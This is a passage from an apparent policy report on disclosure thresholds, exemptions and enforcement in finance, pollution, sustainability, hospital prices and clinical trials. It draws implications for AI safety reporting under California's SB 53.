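An obvious remedy for crowding out is to apply the rules to more firms. In *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, Breuer tried to measure how an industry changes as the share of its firms that must report rises. European countries set different size thresholds for reporting, and a given threshold, such as 50 employees, catches more firms in labour-intensive industries than in others. To separate the effect of the law from that of firms' growth, Breuer applied each country's thresholds to a standard distribution of firm sizes for each industry. The original version, published in 2021, found that requiring another 10% of firms to report raised the rate of new firm entry by 6%, spread ownership more widely and increased competition.

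Those findings no longer stand as published. *Correction to “How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?”* (Breuer 2025) reports errors in the code that built the measure of how many firms the rules bound. The corrected evidence on ownership and competition is weaker, and the evidence on entry is mixed, so the 6% figure is unreliable. Neither version has clear evidence that compulsory reporting makes industries more efficient. The finding that compulsory audits discourage new firms from entering survived the correction, and it gives some support to bills like the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits only of large developers.

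Reporting can also discourage innovation if it shows competitors where the profits are. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019, revised 2025), Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke combine the European thresholds with a large innovation survey covering 2000 to 2018. They find that requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to report is associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovate. The average firm spends less on innovation, but the industry's total spending does not fall because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spend more. Regulated firms lose by revealing information about their business, while other firms, especially large ones, gain by reading it.

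The German reform is a check that does not rely on the thresholds. After it, even total innovation spending fell at the local level, mainly in niche markets with only one or two firms. A small manufacturer that had earned good margins on a specialised part now had to disclose them publicly. Breuer and colleagues cannot tell whether small firms suffer more because secrecy matters more to them, or because the European rules vary mostly for small firms while the largest must always report.

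AI laws put the disclosure burden on the opposite end of the market from these accounting rules. Under California's SB 53, large developers publish reports that small ones can read, so any benefit from reading rivals' reports should go mainly to small developers. Safety reports also probably reveal less to competitors than accounts do, because accounts show profit margins, while a safety report can leave out how a developer makes money. A safety report might still show competitors which capabilities are achievable.

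### Companies that left instead of reporting

A broader rule also has to reach companies that would rather leave the market it covers. Until 1999, small American companies could have their shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for shares outside the main exchanges, without filing regular accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A new rule, phased in by June 2000, removed companies that did not file with the SEC or with a banking or insurance regulator. The SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains that their shares could still trade through another system, such as the Pink Sheets.

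Many companies left the Bulletin Board when it began requiring them to file accounts. Knowledge at Wharton, drawing on research by Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz, reported that the phase-in applied to 5,613 companies in January 1999, and that only 1,920 of them, or 34%, still traded on the Bulletin Board in June 2001. Of those that had not been filing before, 74% left. The number of securities on the Pink Sheets rose from about 3,000 to more than 6,000. Disclosure on the Bulletin Board became nearly complete, but much of the improvement came from non-filing companies moving to the Pink Sheets.

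Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that shares in Bulletin Board companies that had always filed rose in price and became permanently easier to trade, although their own duties had not changed. They attribute this to spillover. Newly compliant companies' shares also became easier to trade. Investors may simply have thought more highly of the Bulletin Board once the companies that did not file had gone, which would be a benefit of sorting companies rather than of reading their reports.

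Twenty years later the SEC attached much harsher consequences to leaving. Rules it adopted in 2020 barred brokers from publishing price quotations for companies that provided no current information. *When Disclosure Pays*, by Bartlett and Honigsberg, follows more than 3,000 securities without current disclosures. About 800 firms began to disclose before the deadline in September 2021. The rest lost their public quotations, and the share of their securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90% to under 15%.

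Roughly three quarters of the silent companies therefore stayed silent both times, even though the penalty for silence was far harsher in 2021. The two groups are not really comparable, since a company that had held out until 2021 presumably had strong reasons, and some may have been nearly defunct.

When companies did disclose, their shares outperformed the market by 19.5% over three days. Even companies that reported no revenue or growing losses gained, which suggests that investors valued continued access to a public market as well as the information.

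de Fontenay (2017), in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company*, argues that the same problem affects the American stock market as a whole. Public companies once accepted heavy disclosure duties in return for the exclusive right to raise money from the general public. Private companies can now raise huge sums without going public, and they and their investors can use public companies' share prices and reports for free. De Fontenay thinks this cannot last, because companies have little reason to stay public and subsidise their private competitors, and if too many leave, private companies will lose the information they depend on.

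The number of listed American companies fell by half, from 7,322 in 1996 to 3,671 in 2016, according to figures reproduced in de Fontenay's *The New Public/Private Equilibrium* (2023). Free-riding may have contributed, but it need not be the cause. Ewens and Farre-Mensa, in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, attribute the decline partly to a 1996 law that made private capital easier to raise. They argue that founders prefer to keep control and that this lets them do so.

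### Whether small AI developers would publish less

No study in this literature covers AI developers, so what follows is inference. Small developers probably gain from larger rivals' safety reports, especially if they build on a larger company's model. The gain is smaller for a start-up that trains its own model and designs its own safeguards.

Unlike the disclosures in the simple model, safety reports can raise or lower readers' opinion of a rival as well as make readers more certain of it. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has seen no reports and expects testers to get past the safeguards of model A or model B in 15% of attempts. A's developer then reports 3%. If the insurer thinks half of any surprise about A also applies to B, its estimate for B falls by 6 points, to 9%. If B's true rate is 10%, publishing that figure would have improved the insurer's opinion of B before A's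 report, but would worsen it afterwards.

If A's developer had instead reported 25%, the estimate for B would have risen to 20%, and B's developer would have had more reason to publish than before. Reassuring reports therefore crowd out disclosure by middling rivals, and alarming ones draw it out. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, which makes reassuring reports more likely. (The example assumes that the insurer reads nothing into B's silence, as many Los Angeles diners seem to have read nothing into a missing card. A more suspicious insurer would make silence less attractive.)

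The German estimate of 35% is probably too high for AI at present. Exempt German firms cut their own disclosure most where the law forced many similar firms to publish far more than they would have chosen to. SB 53 probably binds only about five large developers, and their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Many small exempt developers also publish little about safety, so they have little to cut. The effect could grow if Congress required audits that made the large developers' reports more credible, because customers would then have less need to question other developers.

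Large developers' reports can also lead smaller developers to disclose more. A company's accounts do not make its rival's bookkeeping cheaper, but a developer that publishes a safety test in full, with its questions and scoring, lets smaller developers run the same test. In the formula above, suppose that large developers' reports raise h from 1 to 2 but also cut a small developer's cost of disclosure, c, to a quarter. The total precision the small developer aims for doubles from 4 to 8, and its own contribution rises from 3 to 6, even though readers already know more about it. A report that gives only a score raises h without lowering c.

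Leaving the disclosure rules is harder for a large AI developer than it was for a company on the Bulletin Board, because the developer cannot easily give up the revenue that makes it large under SB 53. The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it by a tenth to fall below the threshold, as some German companies stay just under their size limits, and outsiders could not tell.

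## What is lost when pollution and sustainability thresholds rise

A developer can stay under a threshold by training a slightly smaller model. Legislators can also raise the threshold, as California's did with the revenue threshold in SB 53, and they often argue that the newly exempt firms account for very little of the problem. The United States raised the thresholds for its pollution reports in 2006, and the European Union did the same for its sustainability reports in 2026. The argument was correct in the American case, but many readers still stood to lose information they used.

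### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people. A month later it emerged that a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had leaked the same chemical at least 28 times. Congress responded in 1986 with a right-to-know law that requires the facilities it covers to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory, where people can look up their county or zip code.

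The law requires a facility in a listed industry to report on a chemical only if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in most cases, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical in a year or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The thresholds for lead and mercury are far lower. These quantity thresholds all depend on how much of a chemical the facility handles, not how much it releases.

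Another threshold determines how much detail a facility must give. On the standard form, the facility reports the quantities of a chemical it released into air, water and land, and the quantities it recycled or treated. The short form names the facility and the chemical but gives no quantities. From 1995, a facility could use the short form if its total waste of the chemical, including releases, was no more than 500 pounds. EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, issued in December 2006, raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, of which the facility could release up to 2,000. It also allowed the short form for some uses of lead, mercury and other chemicals that build up in the body, provided that the facility released none.

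EPA records every short form in its database as the midpoint of the permitted range. Under the new limit, the midpoint was 1,000 pounds, so plants that released 50 and 1,950 pounds would look identical.

### A small share of the pollution and a large share of the reports

EPA estimated that if every eligible facility switched to the short form, the public would lose details of 5.7 million pounds of releases a year, or 0.14% of the national total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the same rule in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), using the reports for 2005.

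| What is counted | Largest possible loss of detail |
| --- | --- |
| Pounds of chemicals released | 0.14% (EPA's estimate) |
| Detailed reports | 22,200, or 28% |
| Facilities that could stop giving any quantities | 3,565, or about 15% of those reporting |
| Counties losing detail on at least one chemical | More than 1,700 |
| Counties losing detail on every chemical | 64 |

These figures are compatible because a few very large releases make up most of the total. The average detailed report in 2005 covered about 57,000 pounds (4.5 billion pounds divided by roughly 79,000 reports), while the average report that could disappear covered about 260 pounds.

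The change would hardly affect estimates of national pollution, but a family living near the ATSC Marine Terminal, a petroleum storage site in Los Angeles County, might lose every figure it had on the terminal's releases. The terminal had reported releasing 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene, and less than 2,000 pounds of each. Because the 2,000-pound limit applied to each chemical separately, a facility like this could release almost 26,000 pounds in total without publishing any quantities. GAO also told Congress that many of the affected facilities were in minority and low-income communities.

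Some officials needed the local figures too. Ohio, for example, compared facilities' reports with their permits to decide which ones to inspect.

GAO's figures are forecasts of the largest possible loss. Under the old limit, facilities had used the short form for only 54% of eligible reports. At the same rate, the new limit would have removed detail from about 12,000 reports instead of 22,200. Some facilities had filed the detailed form even when they could have used the short one, because they wanted to show how much pollution they had prevented. If that continued, the facilities that had prevented the least pollution would be the most likely to switch.

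EPA estimated that the rule would save facilities $6 million a year, or about $900 for each of the 6,620 facilities that could switch at least one report. GAO thought the savings were about a quarter lower. The rule would cut the total time facilities spent on reporting by 3%. EPA's reporting software had already cut the work by an estimated 15% without removing any information from the public record.

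EPA staff had dropped the idea of a higher release limit because of its effect on the Inventory, but senior managers revived it after pressure from the White House budget office. Public comments overwhelmingly opposed the plan. The agency's scientific advisers warned that researchers would no longer be able to compare releases over time or between facilities.

Congress ordered a reversal in March 2009. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Form A Eligibility Revisions* (2009) restored the 500-pound limit and ended use of the short form for chemicals that build up in the body, effective that April. Because facilities file by July for the previous calendar year, the higher limits had applied to about two years of data.

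SB 53's basic transparency report is something like a short form, and it is all that a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish.

### Plants that drop out of the data

Even readers who care only about totals can be misled if they forget the threshold. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,050. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 990. Its actual releases have fallen by 6%, but because it no longer has to report, its reported releases fall to zero.

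Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that up to 40% of the decline in reported toxic releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds. Researchers who sorted plants into four performance groups without allowing for the thresholds could also misclassify a plant up to 45% of the time.

These estimates don't show that plants were avoiding the rule. A plant may use less solvent because its orders have fallen or because it has found a safer substitute, as the law's supporters hope. Deliberate avoidance would tend to produce bunching, with unusually many plants just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. But bunching is hard to detect in a disclosure database because the plants just below the threshold are missing from it. Researchers could check for it in Germany because small companies still had to publish a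 basic balance sheet. They could do the same for AI if exempt developers filed a short statement of their training compute.

### Power plants above and below 25,000 tons

Since 2010 the EPA has required American facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, which it publishes. The programme covers about 8,000 facilities and half of national emissions, and does not require anyone to emit less. Researchers can rarely see emissions on both sides of a reporting threshold, but they can for power plants, because the government already collected emissions data on plants of every size.

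*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses these data to track 2,055 plants burning coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. The older data were public but scattered and hard to use, so the study tests the effect of making information more prominent, rather than of first releasing it.

Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% at reporting plants relative to other plants. The fall was larger at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, which suggests that shareholder pressure contributed.

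Yang and colleagues conclude that companies owning both reporting plants and smaller plants outside the programme shifted emissions to the plants it did not cover. Emissions per unit of electricity at these companies' unreported plants rose by 25% in one version of the calculation and 56% in another, relative to plants whose owners had nothing to report. (The study treats its logarithmic coefficients as percentages, and exact conversion gives about 28% and 74%.) The average across all of a company's plants did not change significantly.

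The evidence for this shift is much weaker than the evidence for the 7% fall. Chance alone would produce a result as large as the lower estimate nearly one time in ten. The comparison group, companies with no reporting plants, is also tiny. Of the 744 observations in the company data, each covering one company in one year, 93% come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 for the comparison group. Because the study measures emissions per unit of electricity, it also doesn't directly show that companies moved production from one plant to another.

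Plant sizes cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' argument that the flat company average must reflect increases at the unreported plants. If a company has one plant emitting 1,000,000 tons and another emitting 20,000, and both produce as much electricity as before, a 7% cut at the large plant lowers emissions by 70,000 tons, while even a 74% rise at the small one adds only 14,800. The company would need almost five such small plants to cancel the large plant's reduction. The average company in the study owned about four reporting plants and one or two others. Unless the average weights small plants far more heavily than their output justifies, the flat result is probably due more to imprecise estimates or some other change.

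If companies did shift emissions, the effect on the climate was therefore probably modest, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The shift would matter more to people living beside a small plant that had started burning dirtier fuel. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that firms affected by the same programme reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business, but not their total emissions.

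A large AI developer can also have models both above and below a threshold. Under SB 53, it could concentrate its safety work on its flagship and do less for a small model trained with too little computing power for the law to cover it. There is no evidence that any developer has done this. But the power plant study was possible only because the government had data on plants that the programme left out, and nobody has comparable data on AI models.

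### Europe's cut to sustainability reporting

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report their effects on people and the environment, and the related risks to their business. JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains that the original rules covered large companies that met two of three conditions: 250 employees, €25 million in assets and €50 million in turnover. Under the final rules, a company must have both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

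Requiring companies to meet both conditions matters as much as raising the thresholds. A commodity trader with 200 employees, €1 billion in assets and €10 billion in turnover would have had to report under the original rules, as would a cleaning company with 8,000 employees and €300 million in turnover. Both are now exempt. An investor might reasonably want to know the trader's climate risks, and a trade union might want to know how the cleaning company treats its staff.

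The European Commission's February 2025 proposal would have removed about 80% of companies from mandatory sustainability reporting, according to ESG Today's *ECB Warns EU Against Removing 80% of Companies from Mandatory Sustainability Reporting*. The European Parliament and the member states went further, and RegTech Analyst's *ECB warns EU reporting overhaul risks transparency* puts the final figure at about 90%. If both figures are right, the negotiations halved the number of companies that would still have to report, from about 20% of the original group to about 10%.

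The case for the cut is based on cost. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cites a report on European competitiveness that called sustainability reporting "a major source of regulatory burden". The preamble also argues that the largest companies have the greatest effects on society and the environment and can most easily afford to report. Like the cost argument for a narrow SB 53, this supports requiring less of smaller companies, but not exempting them entirely.

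The European Central Bank (ECB) proposed a compromise along those lines, in which companies with 500 to 1,000 employees would keep reporting under simpler standards, according to ECIIA's *ECB Calls for Proportional Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2025). In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank*, the ECB argued that investors and lenders need such reports to understand and price financial risks. For instance, a bank lending to a factory on a flood plain needs information about that factory, which an industry average doesn't provide. The final law did not adopt the compromise.

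ECB staff later objected to changes that cut the number of mandatory items in the reporting standards themselves by 61%. They warned that the changes could "significantly reduce transparency for investors and other market participants", according to RegTech Analyst. Investors would then have reports from fewer companies, with less detail in each.

### The voluntary standard

Exempt companies can still report under a simpler voluntary standard. The Los Angeles restaurant grade cards give some reason to think that a recognised format would encourage disclosure, though readers still won't be able to tell why a company has not reported.

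The voluntary standard also limits what exempt companies have to tell their customers. When a large company gathers information for its sustainability report, it may not require a supplier with up to 1,000 employees to provide more than the standard contains. The supplier has a legal right to refuse, and the large company may use an estimate instead. This protects small suppliers from long questionnaires, but the reports of covered companies will contain less about exempt ones.

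The limit does not apply to questions asked for other purposes, such as managing risk. The bank in the earlier example can still question the factory before lending to it. The factory's neighbours have no loan to withhold, so they depend more on what it publishes.

Under certain conditions, the directive lets a company leave out information that would seriously damage its commercial position, but the company can't claim such damage merely because rivals outside the European Union don't have to publish the same information. An AI developer would be making much the same complaint about partial coverage if it wanted to withhold a poor test result because its competitors were exempt.

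The new thresholds are law, but their effects on costs and investors have only been forecast. The directive entered into force only in March 2026, and A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* notes that an earlier directive had already postponed some of the duties. Investors therefore never received much of the promised information they now stand to lose.

A better test will come soon. According to Janknecht's *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, large public-interest companies (including listed companies and banks) with more than 500 employees remain subject to the rules for financial years starting from 2024 to 2026. Those that fall below the new thresholds can then stop reporting. Researchers will be able to see which of them continue and whether the ones that stop had worse results.

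### AI readers who need a particular report

Suppose that five large developers handle 95% of all requests to AI models and that a disclosure rule covers only those five. A legislator who wants to know what the most widely used models can do would get good information from their reports. But a hospital considering a diagnostic model from a small exempt developer is like the family near the petroleum terminal. It can't learn from the large developers' reports how often this model's safeguards fail or how often it gives dangerous advice.

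The insurer choosing between models A and B has the same problem if B's developer is exempt, but it can at least ask questions before signing a contract. The hospital's patients can't do that, and neither can a company whose systems have been attacked with the help of an exempt developer's open-weight model, though its security staff urgently need to know what that model can do. Employees of an exempt developer may also want to compare its public promises with what they see at work, and a larger rival's report doesn't help them do that.

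The share of requests that a rule covers may be especially misleading for misuse. A person planning a cyberattack can try one model after another until one of them helps, whereas smoke from a factory doesn't drift toward the least regulated place. If the five large developers refuse, the attempts will tend to end up with a developer that handles some of the remaining 5% of requests. A rule that covers 95% of ordinary use could therefore cover a much smaller share of successful misuse.

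## Hospitals and clinical trial sponsors that fail to report

The family near the petroleum terminal stood to lose figures because the law no longer required them. Reports that the law does require can also be missing, like the AI training summaries in Europe. Two American disclosure rules, one for hospital prices and one for clinical trial results, show how many required reports can go missing. Outsiders can measure this in both cases because they know roughly which reports should exist.

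### What hospitals must publish

American hospitals used to treat the prices they negotiated with insurers as trade secrets, so an employer paying for its staff's care could not tell whether its insurer had got a good deal. Since 1 January 2021, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, has required hospitals to post their prices online. According to GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a hospital must post a machine-readable file covering everything it charges for. It must also give patients either a readable price list for at least 300 services they can plan ahead, such as a colonoscopy, or an online tool that estimates what they would pay.

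The file has to show five types of price for each service. Suppose a scan has a list price of $3,000 and a cash price of $900, and the hospital has agreed to charge insurer X $700 and insurer Y $1,400. The file must give all four prices and identify $700 as the lowest negotiated price and $1,400 as the highest. Insurer Y can then see that it pays twice as much as insurer X and ask the hospital why.

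Hospital price disclosure rules are meant to let people compare prices. Hospitals had kept their prices private for decades, and many continued to do so after the law required them to publish. Under the unraveling argument, the cheaper hospitals should have posted their prices even without a law, because every hospital has prices and none has an innocent reason to withhold them.

### Why compliance counts disagree

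It is hard to say how many hospitals fail to comply with the price transparency rule. Edward Kong and Yunan Ji examined 4,377 acute-care hospitals, according to Medical Xpress' *Compliance with CMS price transparency rule found to improve with penalty increases* (2023). CMS officials made their own estimate for November 2022. *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), randomly sampled 100 hospitals. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a group that campaigns for open prices, reviewed 2,000 hospitals, according to Axios' *A quarter of hospitals in full compliance with transparency rule* (2023).

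| Who counted | What a hospital had to do to pass | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and Ji, for 2022 | Post a file with each insurer's negotiated prices by service code | 87.7% |
| CMS officials, for November 2022 | Meet the requirements for both the file and the patient list | 70% |
| Inspector general | Meet the requirements for both the file and the patient list | 54% (estimate for 5,879 hospitals) |
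| PatientRightsAdvocate.org, early 2023 | Meet every requirement, as the group reads them | 24.5% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of compliance. A hospital that posts prices for nine of its ten insurers could pass Kong and Ji's test but fail the campaigners'. HFMA's *Healthcare Price Transparency News* describes the campaigners' standards as apparently stricter than CMS intended. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which lobbies for hospitals, disputes the 24.5% figure and prefers CMS's. Only 5.8% of the hospitals in the campaigners' count were totally non-compliant, so most of the failures were incomplete disclosures.

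The inspector general's estimate is probably the most useful of the four, because the auditors chose hospitals at random and had no stake in the result. In their sample, 37 hospitals failed. The auditors had sampled some groups of hospitals more heavily than others, and correcting for this raised the estimated failure rate to 46%.

The campaigners' figures are better for tracking one standard over time, although the rule has changed. The share of hospitals they judged compliant fell to 21.1% in 2024, and *Just 21% of U.S. hospitals complying with federal price transparency rule* reports that 449 hospitals that had passed in February failed the later review. CMS had introduced a compulsory file format that July, so some of these hospitals may have failed without changing what they published. In September 2026 the group's *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026) put compliance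 at 49.4%, its highest yet, but WFTV reports that only 18% of the hospitals gave prices in dollars for at least half of their items.

### What higher fines changed

In 2021 the maximum fine was $300 a day for any hospital, or $109,500 a year. A large hospital could recover that through one slightly better contract. Since 2022 the daily fine has been $10 per bed, with a minimum of $300 and a maximum of $5,500, according to HealthLeaders. A hospital with 200 beds can now be fined up to $730,000 a year, and one with 550 beds or more about $2 million.

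Compliance in Kong and Ji's study rose from 70.4% in 2021 to 87.7% in 2022. Higher fines seem to explain only a small part of the increase. According to a summary by Mathias (2023), an extra $500,000 in potential fines was associated with a 2.9% increase in compliance. The average hospital's potential fine rose by about $400,000, which at that rate would account for roughly two of the 17.3 percentage points. Hospitals may simply have needed time to build the files.

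CMS also rarely fined anyone. It issued its first two fines in June 2022, to hospitals in Georgia, according to Nixon Peabody's *CMS issues first civil monetary penalty notices to hospitals* (2022). Both soon complied in full, even by the campaigners' standards. GAO found that CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals between 2021 and 2023 and took action against 1,287 of them, but fined only 14. (CMS chose most hospitals for review because someone had complained, so the 74% that failed is a poor guide to hospitals in general.)

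The number is low because CMS first warns a hospital, then asks for a plan to correct the problem, and fines it only if it still does not act. A hospital can therefore post nothing until it is warned, then comply without a fine. The average time from the start of a case to CMS confirming that the hospital had corrected its faults fell from 357 days for cases opened in 2021 to 153 days for those opened in 2023.

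Enforcement has since increased. *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule* reports that CMS sent warnings to more than 500 hospitals in June 2026 and has now fined 28. The added enforcement may help explain why the campaigners' count more than doubled, but the group's two reviews can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of clearer instructions.

### Files that nobody could compare

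GAO interviewed 16 organisations that use hospital prices or represent people who do. Many said they could not use the files to compare prices systematically, even when hospitals had posted them. GAO held the interviews before CMS introduced the standard format, and the organisations' views may not be typical.

Some files were hard to find or required a password. Hospitals arranged their files differently and described the same service in different words. One hospital might charge a flat $12,000 for a knee replacement and another $4,000 a day, so the second is cheaper for a two-day stay but more expensive for a four-day one. Other prices were formulas, such as a percentage of the hospital's total charges. Some prices were plainly wrong, including knee replacements listed at more than $1 million.

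Like a missing report, a blank cell was ambiguous. It could mean that the hospital did not offer the service, had not agreed on a price with that insurer, or had a price but left it out.

CMS has dealt with some of these problems by requiring hospitals, since July 2024, to use a standard layout and affirm that their data are complete and accurate. But the layout does not make a daily charge comparable with a charge for a whole operation, and CMS says it has no power to tell hospitals how to set their prices. CMS also does not routinely check whether the prices are accurate. GAO recommended that it assess this problem, and suggested that it could check random samples or compare the prices with the files that insurers must publish.

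New rules took effect on 1 January 2026, though PriceMyCare's *The 2026 CMS Hospital Price Transparency Rule, Explained* (2026) says CMS delayed enforcement until April. Hospitals must report negotiated amounts more precisely. CMS's *Hospital Price Transparency* says they must also name the chief executive or another senior official responsible for the data, and include standard identification numbers. These numbers make it easier to match a hospital's file with an insurer's. According to GAO, CMS was also testing automated checks for incomplete or inaccurate files by June 2026.

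Matching files works because both parties to a negotiated price must publish it. An AI developer's test result has no matching record unless someone outside the company also runs the test.

### Who used the prices, and what happened to them

Patients have made little use of the prices hospitals post. Many see no reason to compare prices when their insurer pays most of the bill. NPR's *Hospitals are posting prices for patients. It's mostly industry using the data* (2026) reports that insurers and health systems use the data to negotiate with one another.

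Patients who pay for themselves are an exception. In *The hospital price transparency rule is working*, Yaraghi and Pan (2025) compared Florida hospitals that complied with the rule and those that did not, before and after it took effect. Self-paying patients seeking planned treatment became more likely to choose hospitals that had posted their prices, while insured and emergency patients showed no such change. The hospitals chose whether to comply, so those that did may also have attracted patients for other reasons. Still, the result is consistent with some patients avoiding hospitals that had not posted prices, whereas few Los Angeles diners seem to have avoided restaurants without a grade card.

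The evidence on prices is mixed. Axios' *Transparency rules may even out hospital prices* (2024) describes a review by the price-analysis company Turquoise Health of more than 390,000 negotiated rates in the ten largest American metropolitan areas. The review found signs that rates reflected costs more closely, but patients' costs had not fallen across the board. Prices can converge without saving money, since a low-priced hospital that sees its rivals' prices may decide to charge more. A 2024 study of a New York initiative, mentioned by KFF Health News, found a marginal increase in the amounts billed.

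The most informative study on partial coverage is *Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care*, in which Xiao, Boe and colleagues followed prices for 89 billing codes at 228 hospitals from December 2021 to June 2024. Where disclosure of a service's price was 10 percentage points more common, the yearly change in its real price was 0.82 points lower. If that relationship held at all levels of disclosure, real prices would grow 3.3 points a year more slowly in a market with 70% disclosure than in one with 30%. This suggests that the benefit grows gradually with coverage and begins before every hospital reports. However, this is a correlation, and hospitals may have been more willing to disclose in markets where competition was already pushing prices down.

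### Trial results missing from the registry

A clinical trial sponsor, such as a drug company or a university, has more obvious reasons to hide a result than a hospital has to hide a price, because a disappointing trial can end a product. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of the trials it covers to post summary results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within 12 months of collecting the final data on the trial's main question. More detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

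*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full assessment of compliance under those regulations. Sponsors had reported 41% of the trials on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail*, 2020) and 64% when late reports are included, which leaves 36% with no results in the registry (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*). Companies did better than universities and hospitals, but trials sponsored by the American government were the least likely to be reported on time, so a lack of expertise or money does not fully explain the failure to report.

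DeVito and colleagues found no sign of improvement and blamed weak enforcement. The regulator could fine a sponsor $10,000 a day, but as of 2016 it had never done so, according to *The TrialsTracker*, a paper about an automated tool for finding unreported trials.

No later study with the same scope appears to have been published. In February 2020, a court ruled that the reporting duty also covers trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. Narrower studies suggest that many results still don't reach the registry, though some appear elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found registry results for 46% and journal articles for 69%. Many of those trials may have been exempt from reporting, so the 46% is not a compliance rate.

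Unreported trials that are exempt from the law can far outnumber those that violate it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials whose results were overdue in October 2020 by the World Health Organization's standards. Only four of them broke American law, so fining every offender would have produced four more reports. The figure of four comes from the public tracker, which did not yet reflect the court's ruling.

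DeVito and colleagues run a public tracker that shows which sponsors are late and for which trials. They reasonably hope that such an audit "may help" until regulators act, but nobody seems to have measured whether sponsors report sooner after the tracker lists them as late. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because the court ruled within weeks of the study.

The tracker is possible only because sponsors register their trials. A computer can add a year to each trial's completion date and list the trials that are overdue. Nobody can do this for AI safety tests, because developers don't register tests before running them. The public can see when a developer has published no risk assessment, but not when it has run ten tests and published the results of only seven.

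### Ten trials with three missing

Suppose that ten trials compare a drug with a placebo, and each measures how many more patients in a hundred recover with the drug. The results are −3, −1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which average 4. If the sponsors withhold the three worst results, the remaining seven average 6. A doctor who reads every published trial will then believe that the drug's benefit is 50% larger than it is.

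The same number of missing trials can do no damage at all, and a smaller number can do more.

| Results missing | Average of the published results (true average 4) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 |
| The three worst (−3, −1, 2) | 6.0 |
| Three in the middle (3, 4, 5) | 4.0 |
| The three best (7, 8, 9) | 2.3 |
| Only the worst (−3) | 4.8 |

The error in the published average follows a simple rule:

error = share missing × (average of published results − average of missing results).

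If the three worst trials are missing, their results average −0.67. The error is the share missing times the gap between the published and missing averages, or 0.3 × 6.67 = 2. A compliance rate gives only the share missing, so to estimate the error a reader also needs some idea of how the missing results differ from the published ones.

In medicine there is some evidence on that. *The TrialsTracker* cites a review which found that studies with negative or non-significant results were twice as likely to remain unpublished. Suppose that 50 of 100 trials succeed, and that 24% of the successes and 48% of the failures go unreported. Overall 36% are missing, the same share as in DeVito and colleagues' study. Readers then see 38 successes and 26 failures, which makes the success rate look like 59% when it is really 50%. (The example combines two different measures, since the review concerned publication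 and DeVito and colleagues counted registry entries.)

No comparable estimate exists for AI safety tests, so readers cannot correct the published averages in this way.

### Who complies, who hides and who volunteers

Enforcement affects which results are missing as well as how many, and Franke and Simons' model shows how. Franke and Simons give each firm a value v, evenly spread between 0 and 1. The model uses these symbols:

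- p is, as before, the share of firms with no information to disclose.
- A is the value below which an informed firm must disclose.
- q is the intensity of enforcement, between one half and 1. A firm with value v that hides illegally is caught with probability q(A − v)/A, so the worst firms run the greatest risk.
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the penalty, as a multiple of the amount by which silence had inflated the firm's price. The basic version described earlier has ρ = 1.

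Let P be the price that investors pay for a silent firm, and φ the chance of being caught. A firm that hides receives P if it escapes. If it is caught, investors learn its value, and it is left with v − ρ(P − v). It is indifferent between hiding and complying when

(1 − φ)P + φ[v − ρ(P − v)] = v.

Rearranging gives (P − v)[1 − (1 + ρ)φ] = 0. The price of silence is higher than v, so φ must equal 1/(1 + ρ). Putting in the formula for the chance of being caught gives the compliance threshold:

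v = A(1 − 1/((1 + ρ)q)).

Informed firms below this threshold comply, and those between it and A hide. With A = 0.4, ρ = 1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 × (1 − 1/1.6) = 0.15. Raising q to 1 increases it to 0.4 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.20.

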